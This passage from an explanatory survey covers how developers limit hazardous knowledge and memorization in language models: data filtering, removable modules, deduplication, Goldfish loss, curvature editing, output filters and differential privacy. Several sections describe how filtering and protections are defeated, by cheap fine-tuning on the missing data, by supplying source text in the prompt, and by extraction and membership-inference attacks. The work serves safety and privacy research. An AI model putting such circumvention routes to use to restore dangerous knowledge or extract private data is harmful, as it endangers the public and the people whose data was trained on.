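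### What the filter misses

No filter catches everything, and a model can learn a lot from a small amount of missed text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French even though its developers had selected English documents, some of which contained a few French words. Their own best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. When they deliberately added more errors, the filter became much less effective, and the first few errors did the most harm. A stricter cutoff made up for a poor classifier in larger models, but it also removed more harmless text.

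It is also hard to predict which classifier will work. Chen and colleagues compared several on artificial documents written by a language model, and added the most accurate one as a second check on real training data. The resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

Shilov and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of such mistakes by confining a topic to parameters that they could later remove. They reserved a small part of the parameters in each layer of a 254-million-parameter model for biology. Articles labeled as biology could change only the reserved parameters. For some of the other articles, the training procedure switched the reserved parameters off so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles, whose labels were less certain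 in principle, could change any parameter. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

This method works with incomplete labels because the reserved parameters come to specialize in the topic. When the model is then trained on an unlabeled biology article, most of the resulting change still occurs in those parameters. The researchers measured the effect in a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the topic to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the removal, the model was about as capable in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on one million tokens of Spanish.

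On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at any given level of general performance, but it needed 5 to 6 percent more computation to reach that level.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several topics at once, with a separate removable module for each. They compared it with filtering when half the training data had no labels. The filtered model predicted text on the omitted topics as well as an ordinary model does after 85 percent of its training. With removable modules, the figure was 60 percent, which is a clear improvement, but the model could still predict a good deal of the text on those topics.

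Training has to confine the hazardous topic to removable parts of the model from the start. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge into such parts after a model had already learned it. With the same restriction on which parameters could change, the model still answered 68.4 percent of the hazardous questions correctly after the researchers removed those parts. The restriction controls where new knowledge goes but doesn't remove knowledge already stored elsewhere. Two additional techniques reduced the remaining hazardous knowledge.

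### Knowledge with good and bad uses

A vaccine developer needs much of the same virology as someone trying to make a weapon, so removing it to hinder the weapon maker also makes the model less useful to the vaccine developer. O'Brien and colleagues did not have to decide which knowledge was hazardous, because they used an existing set of questions to define what the model should not know. That decision can be difficult. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, a filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science left less biology in the model, but it weakened the model's knowledge of those three subjects too.

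Removable modules offer a partial solution. Roland and colleagues trained one model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialized programming language. Switching each module on or off gives 16 versions of the model, so a company could give a vetted laboratory a version with virology and everyone else a version without it. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in its commercial models. The method can't help where dangerous and harmless uses depend on the same knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

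Another objection is that someone has to choose which topics to filter. *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of safety techniques, warns that a government could use the same filters to keep facts it wants to suppress out of a model. Users would find the omission hard to notice because the model would lack the information rather than refuse to give it.

### Learning it again, looking it up or working it out

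Someone who can download a model can train it further on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted such training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, the most they tested. The filtered models resisted it more than ten times as long as models with protections added after training. The researchers acknowledge that this is still not a large amount of training.

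Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computation would cost less than 100 dollars for someone with suitable data and the necessary skill. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the greater obstacle. The fairly harmless documents and questions they used were part of a collection that cost more than 200,000 dollars to produce.

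Data is a much smaller obstacle for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left them about as good at predicting others. Restoring the lost performance took less than $80 of computation even for the largest model, though the cost rose with size. According to the British AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason it is safe to release a model for anyone to download. These results make that a weak argument when the missing data is easy to obtain.

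A user may not need to retrain a filtered model if they can find the missing information elsewhere and put it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. An additional protection, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, largely prevented this but failed against a stronger attack.

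The researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them from the abstract. The result therefore shows that the filtered models could find answers in a text they were given, but not that they could have helped anyone use the information. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model that finds a document adds little for a person who could find it with a search tool. This is less reassuring if the person needs help to understand the document, or if the useful information is spread across many documents.

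Hazardous knowledge is hardest to leave out when a model can work out what its developers omitted. Feldman's theorem suggests when this is possible, since a learner doesn't need to store what it can predict from the rest of its data. If a dangerous fact follows from textbook chemistry, a filter that keeps the textbooks can't keep the fact from a sufficiently capable model. If the fact could be discovered only by experiment, the model would have to repeat the experiment or find the result elsewhere.

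O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction to explain why filtering works better for scientific facts than for toxic language. Precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can produce offensive text without special knowledge.

Maiwald and colleagues found that their models depended on specific data. Leaving out some families of viruses had little effect on how well a model predicted other families, and training on those other families did not make up for the missing ones. However, permitted data could restore part of the models' ability to predict the effects of mutations. The models did no step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show what a model that reasons at length could deduce.

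Rathi and Radford think filtering might become less effective again in very capable models, which could learn a subject from a handful of examples the filter missed or a few search results. They still expect it to be useful, because a model that has to work out a dangerous answer would need to write out much more reasoning than one that remembers it. That would give monitoring systems more chances to detect it.

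## Reducing memorization without a formal guarantee

Leaving text out of the training data also removes whatever a model could have learned from it. Developers often want a model that learns from a page but can't recite it. They can remove duplicate pages before training, change how the model learns from each page, edit the finished model or check its output. None of these methods proves that a particular detail is safe, but each one tests whether memorization is necessary. If a model loses its memorized text and otherwise performs as well as before, the memorization was unnecessary. If it performs worse, either the text was useful or the method damaged something else.

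### Removing duplicates

Much of the text that models reproduce comes from pages repeated in the training data, so deleting the copies works well. According to Xiong and colleagues, Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on the original data generated ten times as much memorized text as models trained on data without near-duplicates and repeated passages.

Deduplication doesn't seem to reduce ability either. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of research on how language models work, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe deduplication as standard practice and report that it tends to improve performance on new text. One reason may be that the model sees more varied text for the same amount of computation.

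Comparing every pair of documents in a collection of billions would take too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. Software cuts each document into short overlapping runs of words. It turns each run into a number with a hash function, a fixed rule whose results look random, and keeps only the smallest. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals the share of their runs that they have in common. If that share is 80 percent and the software repeats the process with 100 hash functions, about 80 of the 100 numbers will match. The software then needs to compare only documents whose numbers largely match. Gan and colleagues cite a recent version that cut the work from weeks to hours.

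This kind of deduplication finds pages that are mostly the same, but it can miss a paragraph quoted in a thousand different essays. Gan and colleagues describe evidence that models can piece together a passage from versions that only partly overlap. A developer could delete looser matches too, but would then lose some useful text. Alternatively, the developer could keep the duplicates and give them less weight in training. Deduplication also does nothing about a telephone number that appears on only one page.

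Still, a tenfold drop with no apparent loss of ability is strong evidence that most word-for-word memorization in ordinary models comes from repetition and isn't needed for accurate prediction.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Some repetition is deliberate. The training mixture for *VaultGemma* could include the same document up to seven times because Google sampled some sources more heavily than others. In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to train on repeated text without making it easy to recite. The model reads every token, but the loss excludes some of them, such as one in four, so the model is never trained to predict those tokens. If it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess them, and one wrong guess usually makes the rest of the text diverge from the original.

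Suppose the loss ignores one token in $k$, and the model gives probability $p$ to each token it has memorized and $q$ to each one it has to guess. The probability of reciting $n$ tokens is then

$$p^{\,n(1-1/k)}\;q^{\,n/k}$$

Hans and colleagues give an example with $p=0.999$, $q=0.95$ and $k=3$. The model would reproduce a 256-token passage 77 percent of the time under ordinary training, but 1 percent of the time with their method, the Goldfish loss. For a 16-token passage, the figures are 98 and 75 percent, so short passages get much less protection. A telephone number might take up four tokens. If the loss ignores a quarter of all tokens, about 32 percent of such numbers will have no ignored tokens.

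The loss also has to ignore the same tokens in every copy of a passage. If it ignored random tokens each time, the model would eventually learn them all. Hans and colleagues therefore use a hash of the preceding 13 tokens to determine whether to ignore the next one. A much shorter window would interfere with learning common phrases. With seven tokens, for example, the model might never learn that "Power" follows "the Los Angeles Department of Water and".

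In an extreme test, Llama 2 7B was trained on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. It memorized 84 of them word for word with the ordinary loss and none with the Goldfish loss. Models with about a billion parameters were also trained from scratch on a much larger body of text that included 2,000 articles repeated 50 times. When the loss ignored a third or a quarter of the tokens, the models reproduced little more of the articles than a model that had never seen them.

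Scores on standard tests barely changed, but training was less efficient. When the loss excluded a quarter of the tokens, the model had to process 26.7 billion tokens, a third more than usual, to train on 20 billion.

*Democratizing AI* (2025) later applied the method to larger models, while continuing to train models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Exact recitation of the added training text fell to about the same level as for text the models had not seen in that training. It was slightly higher in the 405-billion-parameter model, probably because that model had memorized some of the ignored tokens before the experiment began.

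*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared the ordinary loss with the Goldfish loss in models with up to 8 billion parameters, using passages from old books on Project Gutenberg. It scored each output by the longest sequence of tokens it shared with the original in the same order, allowing gaps, as a fraction of the passage's length. After 128 exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages when trained with the ordinary loss and below 0.4 when trained with the Goldfish loss. This version of the Goldfish loss ignored only 2 percent of tokens, and models trained with it did as well as or better than the ordinary ones on other tests.

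*Apertus* (2025) reports the largest test, on a family of open Swiss models trained with the Goldfish loss on about 15 trillion tokens. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models both scored about 0.18 on Gutenberg passages inserted into the training data, regardless of how often they had seen them. This was no higher than their score on passages they had never seen. Simple decoding often made the models repeat themselves, which could have hidden memorized text, but random sampling gave the same result.

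The exceptions were 22 of the 10,672 passages tested, which scored at least 0.7 and all came from famous texts such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. These texts also appear on many web pages, often with different line breaks. One extra line break changes the hash, so the loss ignores different tokens in each version. If it ignores a quarter of the tokens in each of five versions, only about one token in a thousand is ignored in all five.

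A model trained with the Goldfish loss can keep its general ability without being able to recite training passages. This is much weaker evidence that the model stores less of a passage, because it still learns most of the passage's tokens. Hans and colleagues found that membership inference still worked, with one attack identifying more than 60 percent of the training articles with almost no false positives. The standard tests also include few obscure facts, where the theory predicts that reducing memorization will lower accuracy. If a person's birthday appears on only one page and the loss excludes it there, the model can't learn it.

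### Separate neurons for memorized text

A developer could instead let the model store whole passages, but where they are easy to delete. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first examined why deleting memorized passages is difficult after ordinary training. They trained a small model on 20,000 simple children's stories, plus 100 others that each appeared 128 times. They identified the neurons (the network's individual units) most responsible for the memorized stories and switched them off. This damaged the model's general ability more than removing memorized strings of random tokens did.

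One proposed explanation is that a model stores an ordinary story partly in the neurons it uses for language in general. In a simplified network, training provably favors this shared arrangement over a separate one. Removing a memorized text may therefore make a model worse, even if the text was of no use to it.

Ghosal and colleagues tried to reduce memorization by training a reserved set of neurons only on repeated texts and the main neurons only on other texts, but this failed in two ways. The main neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories, so the model was worse at predicting new ones. They also came to depend on the reserved neurons, so removing those made the model worse still.

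Their own method lets every text change the main neurons. These make up 70 percent of the feed-forward neurons in each layer and are always active, while the rest form a pool. Each text has an identifying number that determines which pool neurons are active, so every copy of the text activates the same ones. Training on other texts gradually overwrites what the main neurons have stored about a given text. The pool neurons are active less often, so they keep more of it. When the model reaches the next copy, it can already use the pool to predict much of the text, so the main neurons have less to learn from it. After training, the developer switches off the pool.

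In the experiment with children's stories, this removed most of the memorization. The loss on the repeated stories rose from almost zero to about two-thirds of what it would be for a model that had not memorized them. Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on one and two billion tokens, mostly web text with some repeated children's stories. Switching off the pool closed at least half the gap between the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The models predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models, and as well as or better than models that had seen each story only once.

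That last comparison separates two effects of repetition. Seeing the stories more often made the models better at that kind of writing, and they kept this benefit after losing much of the memorized text. The remaining memorization could still be serious, though, and Ghosal and colleagues have not tested whether an attacker could extract it. The method also depends on recognizing copies of the same text. It still worked when 10 percent of the copies had the wrong identifying number, but it worked much less well at 50 percent.

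### Falling rates in Google's models

Memorization can also fall without a method designed to reduce it. Google has published memorization rates for successive versions of Gemma, its family of downloadable models. Its researchers run the usual fifty-token test on a large sample of training text. They also count approximate matches, in which the output differs from the original by at most 10 percent.

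The first report, *Gemma* (2024), gave a memorization rate similar to PaLM's, an older Google model. *Gemma 2* (2024) reported rates below 0.1 percent, with even approximate matches much rarer than exact matches in the first version. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reported lower rates than for any earlier model in the comparison, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar fall in Google's commercial models. The models also became more capable over the same period. Between the second and third versions, the largest Gemma model's score rose from 55.6 to 89.0 percent on a test of competition mathematics and from 56.9 to 67.5 percent on a difficult general test.

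A model can therefore become more capable while reciting less of its training data. The trend doesn't show why recitation fell, because Google changed many things at once. *VaultGemma* attributes the drop to changes in architecture and training, and Google also filtered the data to reduce recitation. Another possible cause is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to match the predictions of a larger one. Xiong and colleagues note that nobody has formally analyzed whether memorized text passes from the larger model to the smaller one.

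Approximate copies also declined more slowly than exact copies. They were about 1.5 times as common as exact copies in the first Gemma models and about 24 times as common in the third version. If exact copies had become 100 times rarer over that period, approximate copies would have become only about six times rarer. These rates are averages over a large sample, so they could stay very low even if a model recited a few popular books at length.

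### Editing a finished model

A developer who discovers memorized text after training can try unlearning, which means changing the model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. The most reliable method is to train a new model without the data, but this takes a lot of compute. With less compute, the developer can train the existing model to predict the unwanted text badly while still predicting other text well, or find the parameters that matter most for the unwanted text and switch them off. These alternatives to retraining often reduce the model's general ability. Unlearning also requires the developer to know which texts to remove.

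Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a way to remove memorized text without listing it. Their method measures curvature, which is how steeply the loss rises when a model's parameters change slightly in a particular direction. A direction used for grammar affects almost every text, so its average curvature is high. A direction used to recite one passage may have very high curvature for that passage, but it hardly affects other texts, so its average curvature is close to zero.

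To find the flat directions, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens of text through OLMo 2 7B. They wrote each table of parameters $W$ that they wanted to edit as a sum of simple components:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top},\qquad \text{curvature of component }(i,j)\approx\lambda_i\mu_j$$

Each component responds to one pattern in its input, $v_j$, and produces one pattern in its output, $u_i$. The number $\mu_j$ measures how strongly the input pattern appears in the text, and $\lambda_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to the output pattern. The researchers kept just enough of the highest-curvature components to make up 60 percent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this in only three of the model's 32 layers.

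The edit reduced the share of a set of memorized training passages that the model could recite from 99.9 to 3.4 percent. On a separate set of famous quotations, the share fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent. Some of those remaining successes may be guesses, because the model had to supply only the last eight tokens. After BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that uses examples of memorized text to learn which parameters to switch off, the model could still recite 6 percent of the training passages and 60 percent of the quotations. The curvature edit therefore worked much better on memorized text that had not been targeted for removal, although the researchers did use known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

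The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The average probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about 17 percent, or roughly 0.26 bits per token. Some abilities suffered much more than others:

| Task | Share of original performance after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
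| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit seems to harm mathematics mainly by causing arithmetic errors. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before and correctly arrived at 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, the company's summary of its research, compares this to how people rely on memorized multiplication tables. Merullo and colleagues are less certain, and say the model may have memorized sums or may calculate them with precise machinery that few other tasks use.

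Accuracy fell most on rare facts. The model remained about as good at naming a country's largest city, but its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 percent. This fits Feldman's theory that memorization is useful mainly for rare cases. It doesn't show that a model has to store whole passages to know rare facts, because the edit removes every rarely used component, whether the model uses it for facts, arithmetic or reciting text.

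The same edit improved an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues trained it on ImageNet with random labels on 10 percent of the pictures. Before the edit, the classifier gave the random label to 81.6 percent of those pictures. Afterward, it gave the random label to 3.5 percent and the correct label to 66.5 percent. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. Feldman's theory also predicts that forgetting the memorized labels would help, because most of them were wrong and the network had many correctly labeled pictures to learn from.

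Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased anything completely. Text that their edit suppresses can return after further training, as is true of unlearning in general.

### Blocking copies in the output

A company that runs its own chatbot can stop it from printing long copies of training data without changing the model. For example, software can record every run of ten words in the training data and make the model choose a different word whenever it is about to complete one of them. A Bloom filter makes the record small enough to be practical. It stores each run as a few marks in a long row of bits, at positions chosen by hash functions. To check a run, the software looks for marks at all of that run's positions. It never misses a recorded run, but it sometimes blocks an unrecorded one because other runs have already marked the same positions.

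In a 2023 paper, Ippolito and colleagues proposed a filter that blocks exact copies of training data, but warned that preventing such copies gives a false sense of privacy. A model can change one word in every ten and still reproduce nearly all of a page. It can also paraphrase the page, or give a person's address in a new sentence. Hans and colleagues add that such filters can miss near-duplicates. A filter that also blocked approximate matches would catch more copies, but it would block more legitimate quotations and stock phrases.

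Filters don't change the model, so they have little direct effect on its ability and don't show whether it needed the memorized text. Anyone who can download the model can run it without the filter. A filter can even reveal what is in the training data, if a user notices that the chatbot can't repeat a particular sentence.

### Moving facts out of the model

If a model needs rare facts but its developer doesn't want them in the parameters, the developer can put them in a separate database. When a user asks a question, software searches the database and adds the most relevant entries to the prompt, and the model answers from them. Many chatbots already do this with web pages or company documents. To keep the facts out of the parameters, the developer also has to stop the model from learning them during training. One way is to mark each fact in the training text as something to look up and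 leave its tokens out of the loss. This resembles the Goldfish loss, except that the developer chooses which tokens to leave out.

The curvature edit provides some evidence that this division of labor could work. The edited model lost up to a quarter of its ability to answer factual questions from memory, but it did almost as well as before when the prompt included the source. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could likewise answer questions about biology papers when the prompt included the abstract. Goodfire quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who has suggested that AI agents might even work better with less stored knowledge, and that developers should try to keep only a "cognitive core". But the tests supplied the text the models needed. A real system has to search for the right entry, which is harder when the question uses different words or needs information from many documents.

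A database doesn't get around the theorems. Brown and colleagues' lower bound covers everything a learner keeps from its training data and later uses to make predictions. If $D$ is the database and $M$ now stands for the parameters alone, the bound applies to the two together:

$$I(X;M,D\mid P)=I(X;D\mid P)+I(X;M\mid D,P)=\Omega(nd)$$

The first term is the excess information in the database, and the second is what the parameters add to it. The second can be small only if the first is large. In the game with Alice and Bob, Alice could put her 430 bits in a file instead of a model, but she would still have to send them. In the cluster-labeling task, the best strategy was already a kind of database search.

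Moving the information still has practical advantages. One is that storage is cheap. The 150 billion bits estimated earlier for rare passages are far too many for an 8-billion-parameter model, but they would fit in a file of less than 19 gigabytes.

The developer can also delete an entry without retraining the model. If someone asks a company to remove their telephone number, the company can find the record and erase it, although it also has to check that the database has no other copies and that the model hasn't learned the number. Access can also depend on the user. A hospital could let each doctor search only their own patients' records, which is very hard to arrange when all the records are stored in one set of parameters.

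A database also lets the decision about what is relevant wait until someone makes a query. Alice had to send Bob her whole string in advance, but with a database Bob can ask for the one bit he needs, and the rest can stay private. Anyone who downloads an ordinary model gets all the bits at once.

A database also carries different risks. It holds its text word for word, so a thief who copies it doesn't need an extraction attack, and an authorized user may be able to collect a large part of it by asking many questions. Some of what a model memorizes is also hard to replace with a lookup. A developer can put a chief executive's name in a table, but the edited model also lost some of its arithmetic, which is harder to store that way. Nobody yet knows how much of a model's other knowledge is like arithmetic in this respect.

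## What differential privacy prevents and what it costs

Deduplication, the Goldfish loss and unlearning can all make a model reproduce less of its training data, but none of them limits what a better attack might recover. Differential privacy does, by guaranteeing that adding or removing one training example changes the probability of any training outcome only within a set bound. The bound holds against every attack, including ones not yet invented, regardless of what else the attacker knows. It also applies to useful facts as much as to telephone numbers, which accounts for much of the loss in model performance.

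### The definition

Let $A$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one example. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $O$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in O]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in O]+\delta$$

An outcome can be any property of the finished model, such as whether it completes a particular prompt with a particular telephone number. The privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, limits how much one training example can change the probability of an outcome. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, one example can raise the probability by at most about 11 percent. With $\varepsilon=2$ it can multiply the probability by up to 7.4, and with $\varepsilon=10$ by up to about 22,000.

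The second number, $\delta$, is an extra allowance for rare cases in which the multiplier is not enough. It has to be tiny because a procedure that published each person's record with probability $\delta$ would satisfy the definition. In a dataset of a million people, a $\delta$ of one in a million would permit about one full disclosure.

### Clipping and noise

Each training step calculates a gradient for every example in a batch. A gradient is a list with one number per parameter, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce the loss on that example. Ordinary training averages the gradients and uses the average to adjust the parameters. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and therefore a large effect on the model.

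The standard private method, DP-SGD, makes two changes. It treats each gradient as an arrow and shortens any arrow longer than a fixed length $C$, which is called clipping. It then adds random noise to the total:

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathrm{clip}_C(g_i)+\sigma C\cdot\mathcal N(0,I)\right]$$

Here $B$ is the number of examples in the batch, and $\mathcal N(0,I)$ is a list of independent random numbers from a bell curve, one for each parameter. Clipping limits how much one example can change the model in one step, and the noise makes that change hard to detect.

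For VaultGemma, its one-billion-parameter private model, Google set $\sigma$ to 0.61. In any one direction, the typical noise is only 61 percent of the largest effect a single example can have on the update, which would hide little on its own. Random selection provides the rest of the protection, because each example has only a small chance of entering any particular batch and an observer doesn't know which of the 100,000 training steps used it. A program called a privacy accountant adds up what all the steps could reveal to calculate $\varepsilon$.

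The model can still learn because training adds noise only once per batch, and an average batch held about 518,000 examples. The noise hides a detail from one example, but not the combined effect of thousands of examples that push the parameters in the same direction.

### A telephone number and a yes-or-no question

VaultGemma's guarantee has $\varepsilon\le2$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$, and it covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose a random ten-digit telephone number appears in a single sequence. A model trained without that sequence would give the right number after a certain prompt with probability $10^{-10}$. For a model trained with it, the probability is at most

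$$e^{2}\times10^{-10}+1.1\times10^{-10}\approx8.5\times10^{-10}$$

or about 1 in 1.2 billion. More attempts don't wear the guarantee down. An attacker who tried a million different numbers would succeed 1 time in 10,000 without the sequence and at most about 7 times in 10,000 with it.

Secrets with few possible values get much less protection. Suppose the sequence shows whether someone has a certain disease, and an attacker using a model trained without the sequence would guess right half the time. Multiplying 50 percent by 7.4 gives more than 100 percent, so we apply the definition to the chance of a wrong guess instead. At $\varepsilon=2$, that chance can fall from 0.5 to no less than $0.5/e^2$, or about 0.07, so the attacker could be right up to 93 percent of the time. For membership inference, if half of the candidates are members, the highest possible accuracy is 88 percent. Real attacks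 may do far worse than these limits, but a developer who wants a formal guarantee for yes-or-no secrets needs a much smaller $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the 93 percent limit would fall to 55 percent.

### What counts as one example

If the same number appears in several sequences, we have to apply the definition once for each of them, and the bound loosens quickly. Starting from a probability $p_0$, the limit after $k$ copies is

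$$p_k\;\le\;e^{k\varepsilon}p_0+\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

The table applies this formula to VaultGemma's guarantee.

| Sequences that contain the number | Highest probability of producing it | Highest accuracy on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 billion | 50% |
| 1 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 93% |
| 2 | 1 in 160 million | 99.1% |
| 3 | 1 in 21 million | 99.9% |
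| 7 | 1 in 7,100 | nearly 100% |
| 12 | no limit | nearly 100% |

The table includes a row for seven copies because Google sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate example. At seven copies the limit is about $1.4\times10^{-4}$, more than 160,000 times higher than for one copy. *VaultGemma* reports that the number of copies was below three for most sources. But that number includes only Google's own resampling, and a page may also have many copies on the web.

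The unit of protection can therefore matter as much as $\varepsilon$. If the unit is a sequence, a number repeated ten times within one sequence gets the full guarantee, but a number at the bottom of ten short web pages may get almost none. If the unit is a document, a long medical file counts once, even if it fills fifty sequences. To protect someone who wrote a hundred forum posts, the unit would have to be the person. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers must choose the unit carefully and may need to protect each user as a whole.

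A hospital can apply differential privacy to each patient by grouping its records by patient and limiting each patient's total effect on the model. This is much harder with web text, because a developer often can't tell who wrote a page, and other people may have written most of the text about someone.

### Tests of private models

Google ran its usual fifty-token test on about a million samples of VaultGemma's training data and found no exact or approximate memorization. It found some memorization in every ordinary Gemma model, including Gemma 2, whose older training recipe VaultGemma also uses.

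A result of zero in a million is compatible with a true rate of about three in a million. VaultGemma's data contained roughly 13 billion sequences, so if the sample was representative, the model could have memorized nearly 40,000 of them. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that Google's test probably missed the sequences most likely to be memorized. These presumably include the most repeated sequences, for which the guarantee is weakest.

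Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how repetition affects memorization. They took four trained models with one or two billion parameters and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on new data. This data included 800 email addresses and telephone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before an address or number and checked whether the output contained it.

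Without any protection, Llama 3.2 1B produced 16 percent of the items that appeared five times in its training data and 95 percent of those that appeared twenty times. Clipping without noise reduced this model's leaks to almost none at ten copies, but at fifty copies it leaked every item. For Gemma 3 1B, clipping raised leaks at fifty copies from 62 to 83 percent. With both clipping and noise at $\varepsilon=5$, none of the four models produced any item in 9,600 tests. Ten random attempts at each item also extracted nothing, as did tests at $\varepsilon=8$.

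Private training protected repeated details much better than its formal guarantee requires, at least against these attacks. Under Noor and colleagues' settings, which included a $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$, the bound on the chance of leaking a random telephone number passes 100 percent at four copies, so the guarantee doesn't explain this result. Private pretraining protects only the pretraining data. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma, one of the models they tested, without protection, it leaked 46 percent of the items that appeared fifty times in the fine-tuning data.

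### Why the cost falls on rare facts

The definition doesn't distinguish private details from useful facts. Suppose a person's birthday appears in one obituary, and a model that hasn't seen it would guess the date correctly with probability 1 in 365. At $\varepsilon=2$, a model that has seen it can give the right date at most 2 percent of the time. A second obituary raises the limit to 15 percent, and a third almost removes it. The capital of France appears in so many sequences that the guarantee puts no practical limit on learning it.

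Feldman's theory of the long tail predicts that differential privacy reduces accuracy, because it limits how often a learner can fit the labels of rare examples. With ten equally likely labels and $\varepsilon$ of about 1.8, a private learner can fit at most 60 percent of the singletons whose labels it couldn't have predicted. The limit applies even if the procedure protects only the label.

Feldman calculated the resulting loss for three populations, each with a Zipf distribution of groups:

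| Groups in the population | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Error added by limiting memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

Suppose a speech recognition company has 50,000 recordings of one dialect and 10,000 of another, and the two are equally varied, as in the first two rows. The company gives every speaker the same privacy guarantee, but speakers of the less common dialect lose more than twice as much accuracy, and their error was already higher. The third row shows that a population can also lose more because it is more varied, even with as many examples. Feldman cites experiments in which private training reduced accuracy most for the groups with the least data.

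Feldman suggests that a developer could even out the losses in accuracy by using a looser privacy budget for the groups that lose most, if the gain justifies the added risk. This would be an awkward trade-off, because it would weaken privacy for small groups, whose members are often the easiest to identify.

The conflict is sharper in Brown and colleagues' cluster task, where a nearly perfect model must hold about 25,000 bits of information about each 100,000-bit singleton. They show that a learner with $\varepsilon=2$ and a tiny $\delta$ can hold, on average, fewer than six bits of excess information about each example. A private learner can't come close to the best accuracy on such tasks, even with a privacy budget far too loose to give meaningful protection.

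No amount of data lets a private learner find every possible cutoff, or threshold, on a continuous number line. *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions* (2015) proves this for an infinite set of possible positions when the learner's answer must itself be a cutoff. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) removes that condition and extends the result to every class of problems with an infinite Littlestone dimension, meaning that an opponent can force any number of mistakes on a learner that sees examples one at a time.

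This impossibility matters little in practice. *~Optimal Differentially Private Learning of Thresholds and Quasi-Concave Optimization* (2022) reviews how the required number of examples depends on the number of possible positions, $|X|$. If $\delta$ is zero, the required number grows with $\log|X|$. If $\delta$ can be positive, the known lower bound grows only with $\log^*|X|$, the number of times one must take the logarithm to reach 1 or less. For the $2^{64}$ positions that 64 bits can represent, $\log^*$ is 5, and it is still 5 for $2^{65{,}536}$. The long tail is a much more serious obstacle for language models.

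### What VaultGemma lost

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, which is the same size but was trained without differential privacy, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 from 2019. The table shows four of the tests.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions from memory) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 | about 0 |
| ARC-E (easy school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 | about 25 |
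| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 | 25 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | – | about 33 |

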